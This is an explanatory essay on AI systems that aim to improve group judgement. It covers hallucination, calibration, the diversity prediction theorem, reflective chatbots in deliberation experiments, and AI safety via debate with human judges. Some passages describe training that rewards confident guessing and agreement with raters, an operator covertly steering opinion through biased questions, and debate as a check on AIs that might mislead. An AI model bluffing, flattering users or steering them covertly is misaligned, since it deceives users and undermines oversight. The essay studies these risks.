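# AI systems that help people check their assumptions and think better together: prospects and failure modes

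## What would it mean for AI to make people wiser together?

People act every day on beliefs they have never checked, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now help check them. A chatbot can ask someone for the reasons behind an opinion, an app can calculate how a household's habits affect its energy use, and software can sort thousands of public comments into points of agreement and dispute. Some researchers and developers hope that such systems will raise collective wisdom, meaning how accurate and sound a group's judgement is, as distinct from the judgement of its individual members. The group might be a hospital team, a town council or an electorate.

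When every member of a group judges better, the group often does too, but not always, and part of the reason is arithmetic.

### Three kinds of assumption

Some assumptions are beliefs about facts. Antibiotics kill bacteria but do nothing against flu, which is caused by a virus. In France in 2024, two in five adults did not know this, according to Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina (2025), in *Antibiotic Resistance*. More than a quarter also believed that antibiotic resistance means the human body becomes resistant, when in fact the bacteria do. The correct answers are in any medical reference, so an AI system can do most of what is needed to check such beliefs by looking up the answers and reporting them accurately.

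Beliefs about the effects of one's own actions are harder to check by looking them up. Attari, DeKay and Davidson (2010), in *Public perception of energy consumption and savings*, asked 505 people in the United States for the most effective thing they could do to save energy. The largest group, nearly 20%, named turning off lights, which saves relatively little, as State of the Planet's *Survey Shows Many Are Clueless On How To Save Energy* reported. Only 2.8% mentioned more efficient cars. Lesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) reviewed 14 studies in *Consumers’ perceptions of energy use and energy savings* and found that people often overestimate the electricity use of appliances that need little and underestimate that of appliances that need a lot. General knowledge corrects only part of this, because a household's savings depend on its own building, car and routines, so someone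 has to measure or calculate them.

The third kind is beliefs about what other people think. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, by Andre, Boneva and colleagues, reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, in which 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. (This measures stated willingness, which may be higher than the share who would actually pay.) When asked how many of their compatriots would say yes, people guessed 43% on average, and Our World in Data notes that they guessed too low in every country. Each person knows their own answer, but people still underestimate how many others are willing. The remedy is to ask many people and tell them all the result.

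One decision can rest on all three. A resident voting on a scheme to put heat pumps in every house on the street relies on beliefs about how well the pumps work in cold weather, how a pump would affect the household's own bill, and whether the neighbours would join.

### Where the hope comes from

The idea that computers could help people reason predates the personal computer. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, imagined a person working through a problem by trial and error with the cooperation of a machine, "turning up flaws in the reasoning". In 1957 he had tried to record how he spent his working hours, and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case he needed several hours to put six experiments into comparable form and a few seconds to see what they showed. Licklider admitted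 that a record of one person's work was weak evidence, but he based a division of labour on it, in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines would do the clerical work in between.

Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, had the broader aim of increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person working with tools, language and methods. His example was a hypothetical writing machine that could copy and rearrange passages of old drafts. It would speed up typing, but it would also change how people thought, by letting them write down ideas in any order and sort them out afterwards. Nobody can therefore judge such a tool by its own performance alone.

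Engelbart's 1963 framework deals mainly with the individual, although the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Vision for Humanity* describes his larger aim as collective. Neither he nor Licklider worked out in these papers how the gains of many separately assisted people would add up.

Current writers pay more attention to groups. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, starts from the worry that humanity is developing advanced AI with very little foresight and ever less time. It proposes using AI itself as the remedy, with tools for tasks that range from tracing where a claim came from to helping large groups negotiate. The field is now called "AI for epistemics". Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* uses the term for both getting AI systems to give answers that lead people towards the truth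 and building tools that help users reason. It also argues that many useful tools could probably run on existing models and mostly need somebody to build them. These are design proposals, and Forethought itself calls them early sketches.

Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do* argues for AI that brings disagreements into the open rather than handing out right answers. It draws on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that people correct their mistakes by discussion as well as experience. According to the essay, people who defend a belief pick out the evidence that fits it, so they are worse placed to find its flaws than people who disagree with them. A society that gets its answers from an AI beyond challenge may therefore hold more true beliefs for a while but lose the practice of discussion it needs to catch the next error. The essay also holds that false beliefs tend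 to collapse eventually, but this offers little reassurance when, as it concedes, the collapse sometimes takes centuries.

### Why a language model can be fluent and wrong

Most of the newer systems run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it captures the statistical patterns of that text, so that it can assign probabilities to what might come after any given passage. In post-training, they train it further to answer questions helpfully, often by rewarding the kinds of response that human raters prefer.

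Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how each stage of training leads to confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations. They asked a leading open model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Models learn spelling and grammar thoroughly because these follow rules that show up in almost every sentence. A birthday can't be worked out from other facts, so if it appears once in the training text, or never, there is no pattern to learn, but a date in the right format is still a very probable continuation. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

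Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while a blank earns nothing. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are tuning them to guess. The birthday trial dates from May 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but the argument depends on how models are trained and graded, not on the weakness of any one model.

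*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations. One is a mathematical proof that no LLM can be free of error on every possible input. The other is that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings pulls models towards agreement. More hopefully, the same survey reports that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, so this uncertainty may be detectable even when a model's wording doesn't show it. Good prose is poor evidence that an answer is true, because an LLM writes equally smoothly about things it has learned well and things it has not.

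### Scoring confidence

Readers need stated confidence to be informative. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. But calibration is not enough by itself. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

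The Brier score penalizes both faults. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 80% confident scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if right and 0.8² = 0.64 if wrong. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the gap penalizes overconfidence. A person who is right 80% of the time averages 0.16 by saying 80%, but 0.20 by claiming certainty, because each wrong answer then scores 1.

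*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used the score to compare three LLMs with the pooled forecasts of people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, and the human crowd scored 0.084. All three models put the chance of "yes" too high on average. The models, including GPT-4o, were from an earlier generation and worked only from the question and a short background text, so the gap doesn't show how AI and people compare today. The study also compared single models with a crowd, and crowds have an advantage of their own.

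### When better members make a worse group

Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, states that advantage as the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose several people guess a number and the group adopts the average of their guesses. Then:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean, and measures how much the members differ. Page illustrates the rule with seven experts who predicted the order in which American football teams would pick new players in 2005. Their average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the squared error of their averaged prediction was 34.4, compared with 75 for the best single expert.

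The rule is a mathematical fact, as *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) stresses, so no data could overturn it. The proof splits each person's error into two parts, the difference between the guess and the group's mean and the difference between that mean and the truth. When the errors are squared and averaged over the group, the first part gives the variance and the second gives the group's squared error. The cross term drops out because differences from a mean sum to zero. The average individual squared error therefore equals the variance plus the group's squared error, which is the theorem rearranged. A Brier score is also a squared error, so the same rule covers a group that averages its probabilities.

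Suppose the true value is 100, and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. They then all consult the same AI and revise their guesses.

| | Guesses | Mean | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 80, 110, 125 | 105 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| After advice | 108, 110, 112 | 110 | about 103 | about 3 | 100 |

After the advice, none of the three people is further from the truth, two are much closer, and the average individual error has dropped by more than two thirds. But the group's error has quadrupled. Before the advice, one person guessed too low and two guessed too high, so their errors largely cancelled. Afterwards all three err in the same direction, so their errors no longer cancel.

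If each of the three is going to act alone, the advice helped two of them and left the third no worse off. But if they are a committee that will act on the average of their guesses, it did harm. The prospect of AI that makes people wiser together depends on how it handles this conflict between helping each person and helping the group.

Shared advice can also make a group more accurate. Had the AI drawn the three to 101, 102 and 103, the group's squared error would have fallen to 4, with hardly any variety left. Advice hurts the group only when it reduces variance by more than it reduces the average individual error. But variety is not good in itself, though Page's remark that diversity matters "just as much" as ability can be read that way. If a fourth person who guesses 60 joins the original three, the variance rises from 350 to about 642, but the average individual error rises by more,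 and the group's error goes up from 25 to 39. A group needs members who make different mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not mere spread among the estimates. A weaker forecaster whose errors are independent can therefore add more to a group than a stronger one who repeats what the group already has, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out.

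Asking several AIs may not provide that independence. The errors of the three models in Spiro's test had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three forecasts whose errors have equal variance removes about 53% of that variance at a correlation of 0.2, but only about 15% at 0.77. Spiro found no sign that the models' shared errors had spread to people on Metaculus, though the test was too small to detect a modest effect.

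People and machines do better together, since their mistakes differ more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment by Abels and Lenaerts with groups of 2 to 16 members, in which mixed groups beat both all-human and all-LLM ones. Much also depends on whether people see the AI's answer before they judge. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two procedures on more than 41,000 recorded human decisions, in tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In the usual procedure, a person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer either breaks the tie. The alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, though the researchers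 calculated its results by pairing up existing judgements and did not run it live.

The cause was that people who disagreed with the AI mostly stuck to their own view, rather than herding like the three guessers above. They took the AI's advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right, while an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. Tie-breakers were also worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes, but the AI was right 77% of the time, so the overall effect was still positive. The procedure took a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases. The second person also has to be competent. When the AI explained its advice, the tie-breaking procedure did worse in three of 16 comparisons, all of them on detecting fake hotel reviews, a task at which unaided people were right 51.1% of the time.

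## Can a chatbot that only asks questions get people to examine what they assume?

People who see an AI's answer before they judge may copy it, or may keep their own view even when the AI is right. A reflective chatbot avoids both problems by giving no answer and taking no side. It asks people about their reasoning, so that any change of mind comes from them. Socrates used this method, questioning people about their beliefs until they saw the gaps for themselves. Whether it works depends on how people think about a view they already hold, which varies with what they are asked.

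### Explaining a view and defending it

Most people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms such as toilets and combination locks. Rozenblit and Keil described this in 2002 as the illusion of explanatory depth. Trying to explain a mechanism step by step shows people how little they know.

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, extended the idea to politics. They asked 198 people in the United States to rate how well they understood six policies, such as a flat tax, and then to explain how two of them work. Self-rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Positions also became slightly more moderate. Among people who gave their position both before and after, the average distance from the neutral midpoint fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a possible 3. In a second experiment, people who listed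 reasons for their position instead of explaining the policy did not become more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that reasons can draw on values or hearsay, so people can list them without noticing what they don't know.

The effect on people's sense of understanding has held up better than the effect on their positions. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. As in earlier work, explaining a policy lowered people's sense that they understood it, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. A chatbot that gets people to explain a policy can therefore be expected to make them humbler about it, but not necessarily more moderate.

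*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) draws on two more theories, which disagree about how much people can achieve by thinking alone. The political theorist Robert Goodin argues for "deliberation within", in which citizens weigh competing considerations in their own heads and imagine other people's perspectives. Goodin and Niemeyer found that members of citizens' juries changed their minds more while gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussion.

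Mercier and Sperber are more pessimistic about solitary thought. Their argumentative theory of reasoning (2011) holds that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others, both to produce justifications and to evaluate other people's. Someone thinking alone has no opponent to attack their weak arguments, so they mostly collect support for what they already believe and may end up more convinced of it. A chatbot might provide some of the missing opposition.

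### Seven minutes with a reflective chatbot

Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and MIT, tested this with 1,173 people in the United States, split into 391 groups of three. Each participant read a neutral briefing on one of three policies and rated their agreement with that policy from 1 to 7. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police in public places, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

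Participants then spent seven minutes on one of three activities, assigned at random. Some talked with the chatbot, some watched an unrelated video, and the rest wrote answers to three questions: what their view was and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason. Finally, groups of three who had done the same activity discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, with no AI present.

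The chatbot ran on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and had the same three goals as the written exercise. Its instructions limited it to two or three sentences at a time and to questions that would deepen the person's thinking. It was not allowed to praise, criticise or persuade, or to keep asking for more reasons in support of the same position. It could instead ask how the policy would work in practice, step by step, a conversational version of the exercise used by Fernbach and colleagues. It had no web access, so when people asked for a fact, it suggested a search they could run. Near the end, it summed up their view.

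The chatbot could therefore point out an assumption as well as ask questions. It could also raise one opposing consideration, but not several, because people who feel attacked become defensive. One participant supported the Medicaid requirement on the principle that people who receive help should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how this fitted with the fact that people may need to be healthy before they can work. The participant replied that the question seemed "somewhat circular", and later told the group that the logic was sound but that the policy might unfairly hurt people too ill to work.

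To score the discussions, the researchers adapted the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme that Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for measuring the quality of political deliberation. It rates each message on seven counts:

- whether the speaker responds to the others
- how fully they justify their claims
- whether they appeal to the common good
- respect for the groups that the policy affects
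- respect for other people's proposals
- respect for counterarguments
- attempts to find common ground

A message scores high on the index if it gives a complete reason, acknowledges the other side and suggests a compromise, while "I'm against it" scores low. The index doesn't measure factual accuracy, so a polite, well-argued falsehood can also score high.

Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions by this measure than the video groups (d = 0.31) and the writing groups (d = 0.27). These effects are small to moderate, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had made no difference. Writing gave no detectable improvement over the video.

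The gain over the video was concentrated in the 303 groups that contained both a supporter and an opponent of the policy, where it was d = 0.38. It was close to zero in the other 88 groups, but with so few groups that estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error includes a gain as large as the one in the divided groups.

The chatbot also led more people to reconsider before they met their group.

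| | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change in rating by the end of the study, in scale points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Admitted while reflecting that they lacked knowledge of the policy | 21.5% | 41.7% | not applicable |

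The video had nothing to do with the policies, so 17.4% is how often people change a rating without prompting. By the end of the study, opinions had moved by about the same amount in all three conditions. People who had used the chatbot did more of their reconsidering before the discussion, and the others did more during it.

Compared with the video, writing lowered people's rating of their own understanding (d = −0.20), as the illusion of explanatory depth predicts. This drop came from the people who admitted a gap in their knowledge. Writing also made people's positions slightly more extreme (d = 0.14), which fits Mercier and Sperber's theory, although the chatbot and writing groups did not differ reliably on this.

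People who answered a written list of questions admitted not knowing something about twice as often as people who used the chatbot, probably because they all had to answer a question about what they didn't know, while the chatbot asked it only some of the time. So the list worked better if examining an assumption means noticing that you don't know something. But people who admitted a gap did not argue better afterward, and their justifications were slightly weaker.

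### How strong is the evidence?

Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores might have favoured participants who picked up the chatbot's habits of argument. Li and colleagues had a second model rescore every message, and the two sets of group scores correlated at 0.88. However, the second model was also Google's and could share some of the first one's biases.

They also asked people to score 108 of the messages. For messages that both the people and Gemma judged relevant to the policy, their total scores correlated at 0.70, which is good agreement for this kind of judgement. Agreement was much weaker on some of the separate counts, and the correlation was only 0.05 for respect for groups. The messages people scored came from 36 of the 391 discussions, too few to show whether human judges would find the same modest gap between conditions.

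It is also unclear what improved. The researchers made 21 comparisons, testing the three conditions against each other on each of the seven counts, and only one difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In that comparison, chatbot users justified their claims more fully than writers did. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 21 comparisons, so the rise in the total score is better supported than any explanation for it. Chatbot users also looked up outside information more often, as the chatbot had encouraged them to, so some of the gain may have come from facts they found rather than from reflection.

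Most of the effects on attitudes were short-lived. Just after the seven minutes, chatbot users reported understanding their opponents' reasons slightly better than the writers or the video group did, and feeling slightly more empathy with opponents than the writers did. After the discussion, they no longer had any statistically significant advantage over the video group, though they were still a little more empathetic than the writers and felt better prepared. Li and colleagues suggest that talking to real people gave the other groups much of what the chatbot had already given its users.

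The chatbot also did not stop members of like-minded groups from becoming more extreme. Their positions became more extreme during the discussion in all three conditions. The increase was smallest after the seven-minute conversation with the neutral chatbot, but that difference could be due to chance.

Above all, the experiment did not measure whether anyone became more accurate. Whether to fund public broadcasters is partly a question of values, so opinions on it can't simply be marked right or wrong. But people's reasons also include factual beliefs that can be checked, such as how many people a work requirement would affect. Opinions within groups drew closer together during the discussion, most of all after the chatbot, but people can converge on a worse answer as easily as on a better one, as the committee that takes an AI's advice shows.

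### Trials that measured accuracy

Asking people a question does not give them a fact they lack. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true, with an optional hint written in one of eight styles. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the sportswear company ASICS, the Socratic hint was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" This hint helps only someone who already knows that Knight co-founded Nike.

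Socratic hints did not significantly improve accuracy, but people's confidence rose. People also spent about 18 seconds longer on each claim with Socratic hints than with hints that simply stated the key evidence. Hints that explained the evidence step by step raised the share of correct answers by about 22 percentage points.

This was a small test of Socratic questioning. The researchers wrote the hints by hand, each hint was a single message with no follow-up, and each style covered only five claims, so a style could have done badly because its claims were hard. A conversation might have done better. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with the opposite result, in which Danry and colleagues found that AI explanations framed as questions improved people's judgement of logic more than direct explanations did. The two results are compatible if questions help people use the information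 in front of them, as in a test of logic, but can't make up for missing facts.

In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale when the AI could use evidence, and by 3.8 points when its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned argument. The second version still tried to persuade people, with stories and appeals to feeling, so it was not a reflective chatbot. But the result also suggests that a sympathetic conversation without facts does little to change a false belief.

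*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a four-week study of fake news, provides weak evidence that repeated questioning teaches people to judge better without the AI. People whose AI asked more guided questions were better at spotting false stories before the AI helped them (a correlation of 0.46), and people whose AI gave the answer away at the start did worse. The evidence is weak because people who were already good at the task may have had conversations that led the AI to ask more questions.

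Unlike a person working alone, a group may already have the missing facts among its members. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member saw some information that everyone had and some that nobody else had. The members' information pointed to different candidates, so a group could reliably identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

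An AI facilitator followed the chat in two-thirds of the groups but couldn't see the candidates' ratings. Whenever someone sent a message, it estimated how useful three kinds of intervention would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message, which argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It intervened only if one of them scored above 70 out of 100. Groups with the AI chose correctly 56.5% of the time, whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member, compared with 32.6% for groups without it. When it wrote to the whole group, members also revealed more of the private information about the best candidate.

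Here an AI that supplied no facts and no answer made groups more accurate. The experiment doesn't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the groups received all three kinds of intervention. A choice also counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the improvement may have come from persuading a last dissenter when the other two members already favored the best candidate. The candidates also had an objective ranking that the group could work out by pooling its facts, which few town councils or hiring committees can count on.

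A machine has a clear advantage as devil's advocate because it avoids two problems that people have in the role. In a review of earlier work, *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people often argue half-heartedly for views they don't hold, and that constantly playing the antagonist strains their relations with the team. The same review describes an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate could improve groups' predictions of risk, but only under the right conditions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that the AI's objections had made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But the AI's effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior member doubted that it was worth the effort.

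### Who chooses the questions?

Socratic AI also has a philosophical defence that doesn't depend on accuracy. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that as life becomes more complicated, people who refuse AI help may be unable to act effectively, while people who accept it may have their choices determined by how the AI frames their options. He argues that an AI can avoid this dilemma by asking questions, because people who change their minds after considering a question do so by their own judgement, whoever asked it.

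Koralus uses a standard example from philosophy. Someone defines knowledge as a true belief held for a good reason. A questioner asks them to imagine that it is noon and that they believe so because their watch shows noon, but the watch is broken. Would they know that it is noon? Most people say no, and then see that their definition needs work, without anyone telling them what knowledge is. Koralus wants AI systems to help people reach judgements they would still hold after a suitable range of such questions, a state he calls erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek for questioning).

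The range of questions has to be limited because endless questioning leads to indecision. Somebody or something must therefore choose the questions, and Koralus concedes that this choice can manipulate users. A food delivery app that asks "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" may push a hurried customer towards a meal they would not choose on reflection. He compares a good system to a philosophy tutor, who doesn't try to convert students but whose own views still influence which questions come up. As safeguards, he proposes that users should own and control their systems and that there should be a market in competing sets of questions. He has not tested these design principles.

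Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, developed the idea behind the chatbot in the DeepMind and MIT experiment. In their version, an AI first draws out people's considered opinions, and then an AI combines them into a synthesis. The experiment tested only the first stage. In the full version, a bias in the questions would also affect the synthesis, which is supposed to represent the group.

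The experiment showed no sign of such steering. On each policy, opinions moved in the same direction whether people had used the chatbot, written down their thoughts or watched the video. Li and colleagues still warn that a carefully neutral chatbot could shift public opinion without anyone intending it, and they call for chatbots' instructions to be public and for outside audits. An operator who wanted to shift opinion could follow every rule about tone and length and still do so by asking supporters of a policy harder questions than opponents. Each conversation would look fair to the person in it, so an auditor would have to compare many conversations with supporters and opponents to notice the difference.

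## Does listening to two AIs argue help people judge what is true?

An AI can steer people by choosing which questions to ask or which facts to mention, and someone who hears only that AI is unlikely to notice. One remedy is to have a second AI object. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides between them. The judge may be a person or another AI, and usually knows less about the subject than the debaters. Unlike a reflective chatbot, debaters supply facts, and each is meant to expose what the other gets wrong or leaves out.

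### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the procedure as a way to train AI systems for tasks that are too complicated for people to judge directly. It has five steps:

1. Both AIs receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information.
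5. Only one AI can win, and training rewards each for winning.

Irving and colleagues' debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. A trained debater could then answer questions without a debate each time. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

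"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who decided as soon as the answer seemed obvious could have wrongly ruled out Bali after the first objection. The debate stays short because it follows one line of argument and skips other points about beaches, prices and weather.

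A small version of their mathematical example shows more exactly how an opponent can expose a lie. Suppose an AI claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. It has to say how many are in each half of the range, and it says 15 below 50 and 11 above. The first figure is right, so the second must be wrong, and the opponent points to it. The AI then has to divide the 11 between two smaller ranges, and so on. However it divides a false total, at least one part is false. After at most seven halvings, it is defending a false claim about a single number, for example that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 91 is 7 × 13. A range of a million numbers would take about 20 halvings.

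Irving and colleagues generalise this with a proof. A judge who can make only quick checks can, with one AI's help, settle every problem in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is an algorithm that makes no mistakes, rather than a human. The judge in their one experiment was also a program, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing AIs chose the pixels.

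### What happened with human judges

The usual comparison for debate is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) let AI judges see everything the debaters could, this advantage mostly shrank or vanished. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this pattern as a sign that some of the early gains came from debaters supplying evidence rather than judges getting better at checking arguments.

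Those tests mostly used questions on which judges had no firm opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead tested claims about COVID-19, on which people had strong opinions. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical views. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In each session, a person judged whether a claim was true, stated their confidence, read three rounds of argument and then judged the claim again. They could question the AIs between rounds. GPT-4o, an earlier-generation model, played both the debaters and the lone consultant, and had reference sources to cite. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

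| Share of correct judgements | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy in final accuracy was 15.2 points in the mainstream group and 4.7 points among sceptics, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). A direct test of the difference between the groups was not significant either (p = 0.13), so these results do not establish that debate works better for people with mainstream views.

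Much of debate's advantage in the mainstream group came from judges keeping answers that were already right. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions.

People's confidence ratings were also more accurate after a debate, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so people who had heard two advisers did only slightly better than that, and people who had heard one did worse. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure.

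### How good would a single adviser have to be?

Consultancy is a harsh comparison because nobody would choose an adviser that is wrong half the time. Researchers can split the results by whether the adviser was right and whether the judge initially agreed with it.

| The lone adviser argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer, which the judge already held | 135 | 89.6% |
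| The correct answer, which the judge had rejected | 83 | 74.7% |
| The wrong answer, which the judge already held | 90 | 18.9% |
| The wrong answer, which the judge had rejected | 140 | 49.3% |

The last row is the most worrying, since a wrong adviser persuaded about half of the judges who started with a correct answer to abandon it. Judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right (the first two rows combined) and about 37% of the time when the adviser was wrong (the last two).

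These figures allow a rough calculation that Rahman and colleagues did not make. If an adviser is right with probability p, people who listen to it should end up right with probability 0.84p + 0.37(1 − p). This equals the 70.1% that people reached after debate when p is about 0.70, so a single adviser would need to be right about 70% of the time to match debate.

The calculation assumes that people would react to right and wrong arguments as they did in the experiment. But people who knew that an adviser was usually right would probably trust it more, which would make their judgments better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. The calculation also assumes that people can spot an AI's genuine mistakes as easily as the flaws in its arguments for an assigned wrong answer. Genuine mistakes may be harder to spot if they occur on difficult claims, which are also hard for people to judge.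 Finally, the calculation doesn't account for the debate group being slightly more accurate at the start.

By the same arithmetic, an adviser that is right 90% of the time would bring people to about 79%. They would be more accurate if they copied its answers, as would people in the tests where most stuck to their own view against a more accurate AI. The case for debate is therefore strongest when nobody knows how often the AI is right, or when whoever runs it might want it to mislead. On questions where an AI has a good, verified record, adding a second AI to argue the opposite could make people less accurate than they would be with the first alone.

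### More than one judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on 507 people who knew little about the subject. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. In the basic version of the experiment, each person chose between two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

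Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028). After consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. These separate before-and-after comparisons don't by themselves establish that debate beat consultancy. The debate group began ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the final scores were only about nine points apart. The debate group's final 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

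A debate on one question might also correct a person's wider misunderstanding of the topic. To test this, Carro and colleagues asked some people a different question on the same topic afterwards. Someone who thought that supersonic airliners had never existed might read a debate about US policy on them in the 1970s, and then have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People answered 58.4% of these new questions correctly. The test against guessing gave p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests, so this is no evidence that people did better than chance, although the paper describes it as the benefit carrying over to related questions. The score was close to the 57.6% of people who answered the debated question correctly, but the margin of error on that comparison ran from 13 points worse to 15 points better. The experiment was too small to tell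 whether debate corrects wider beliefs.

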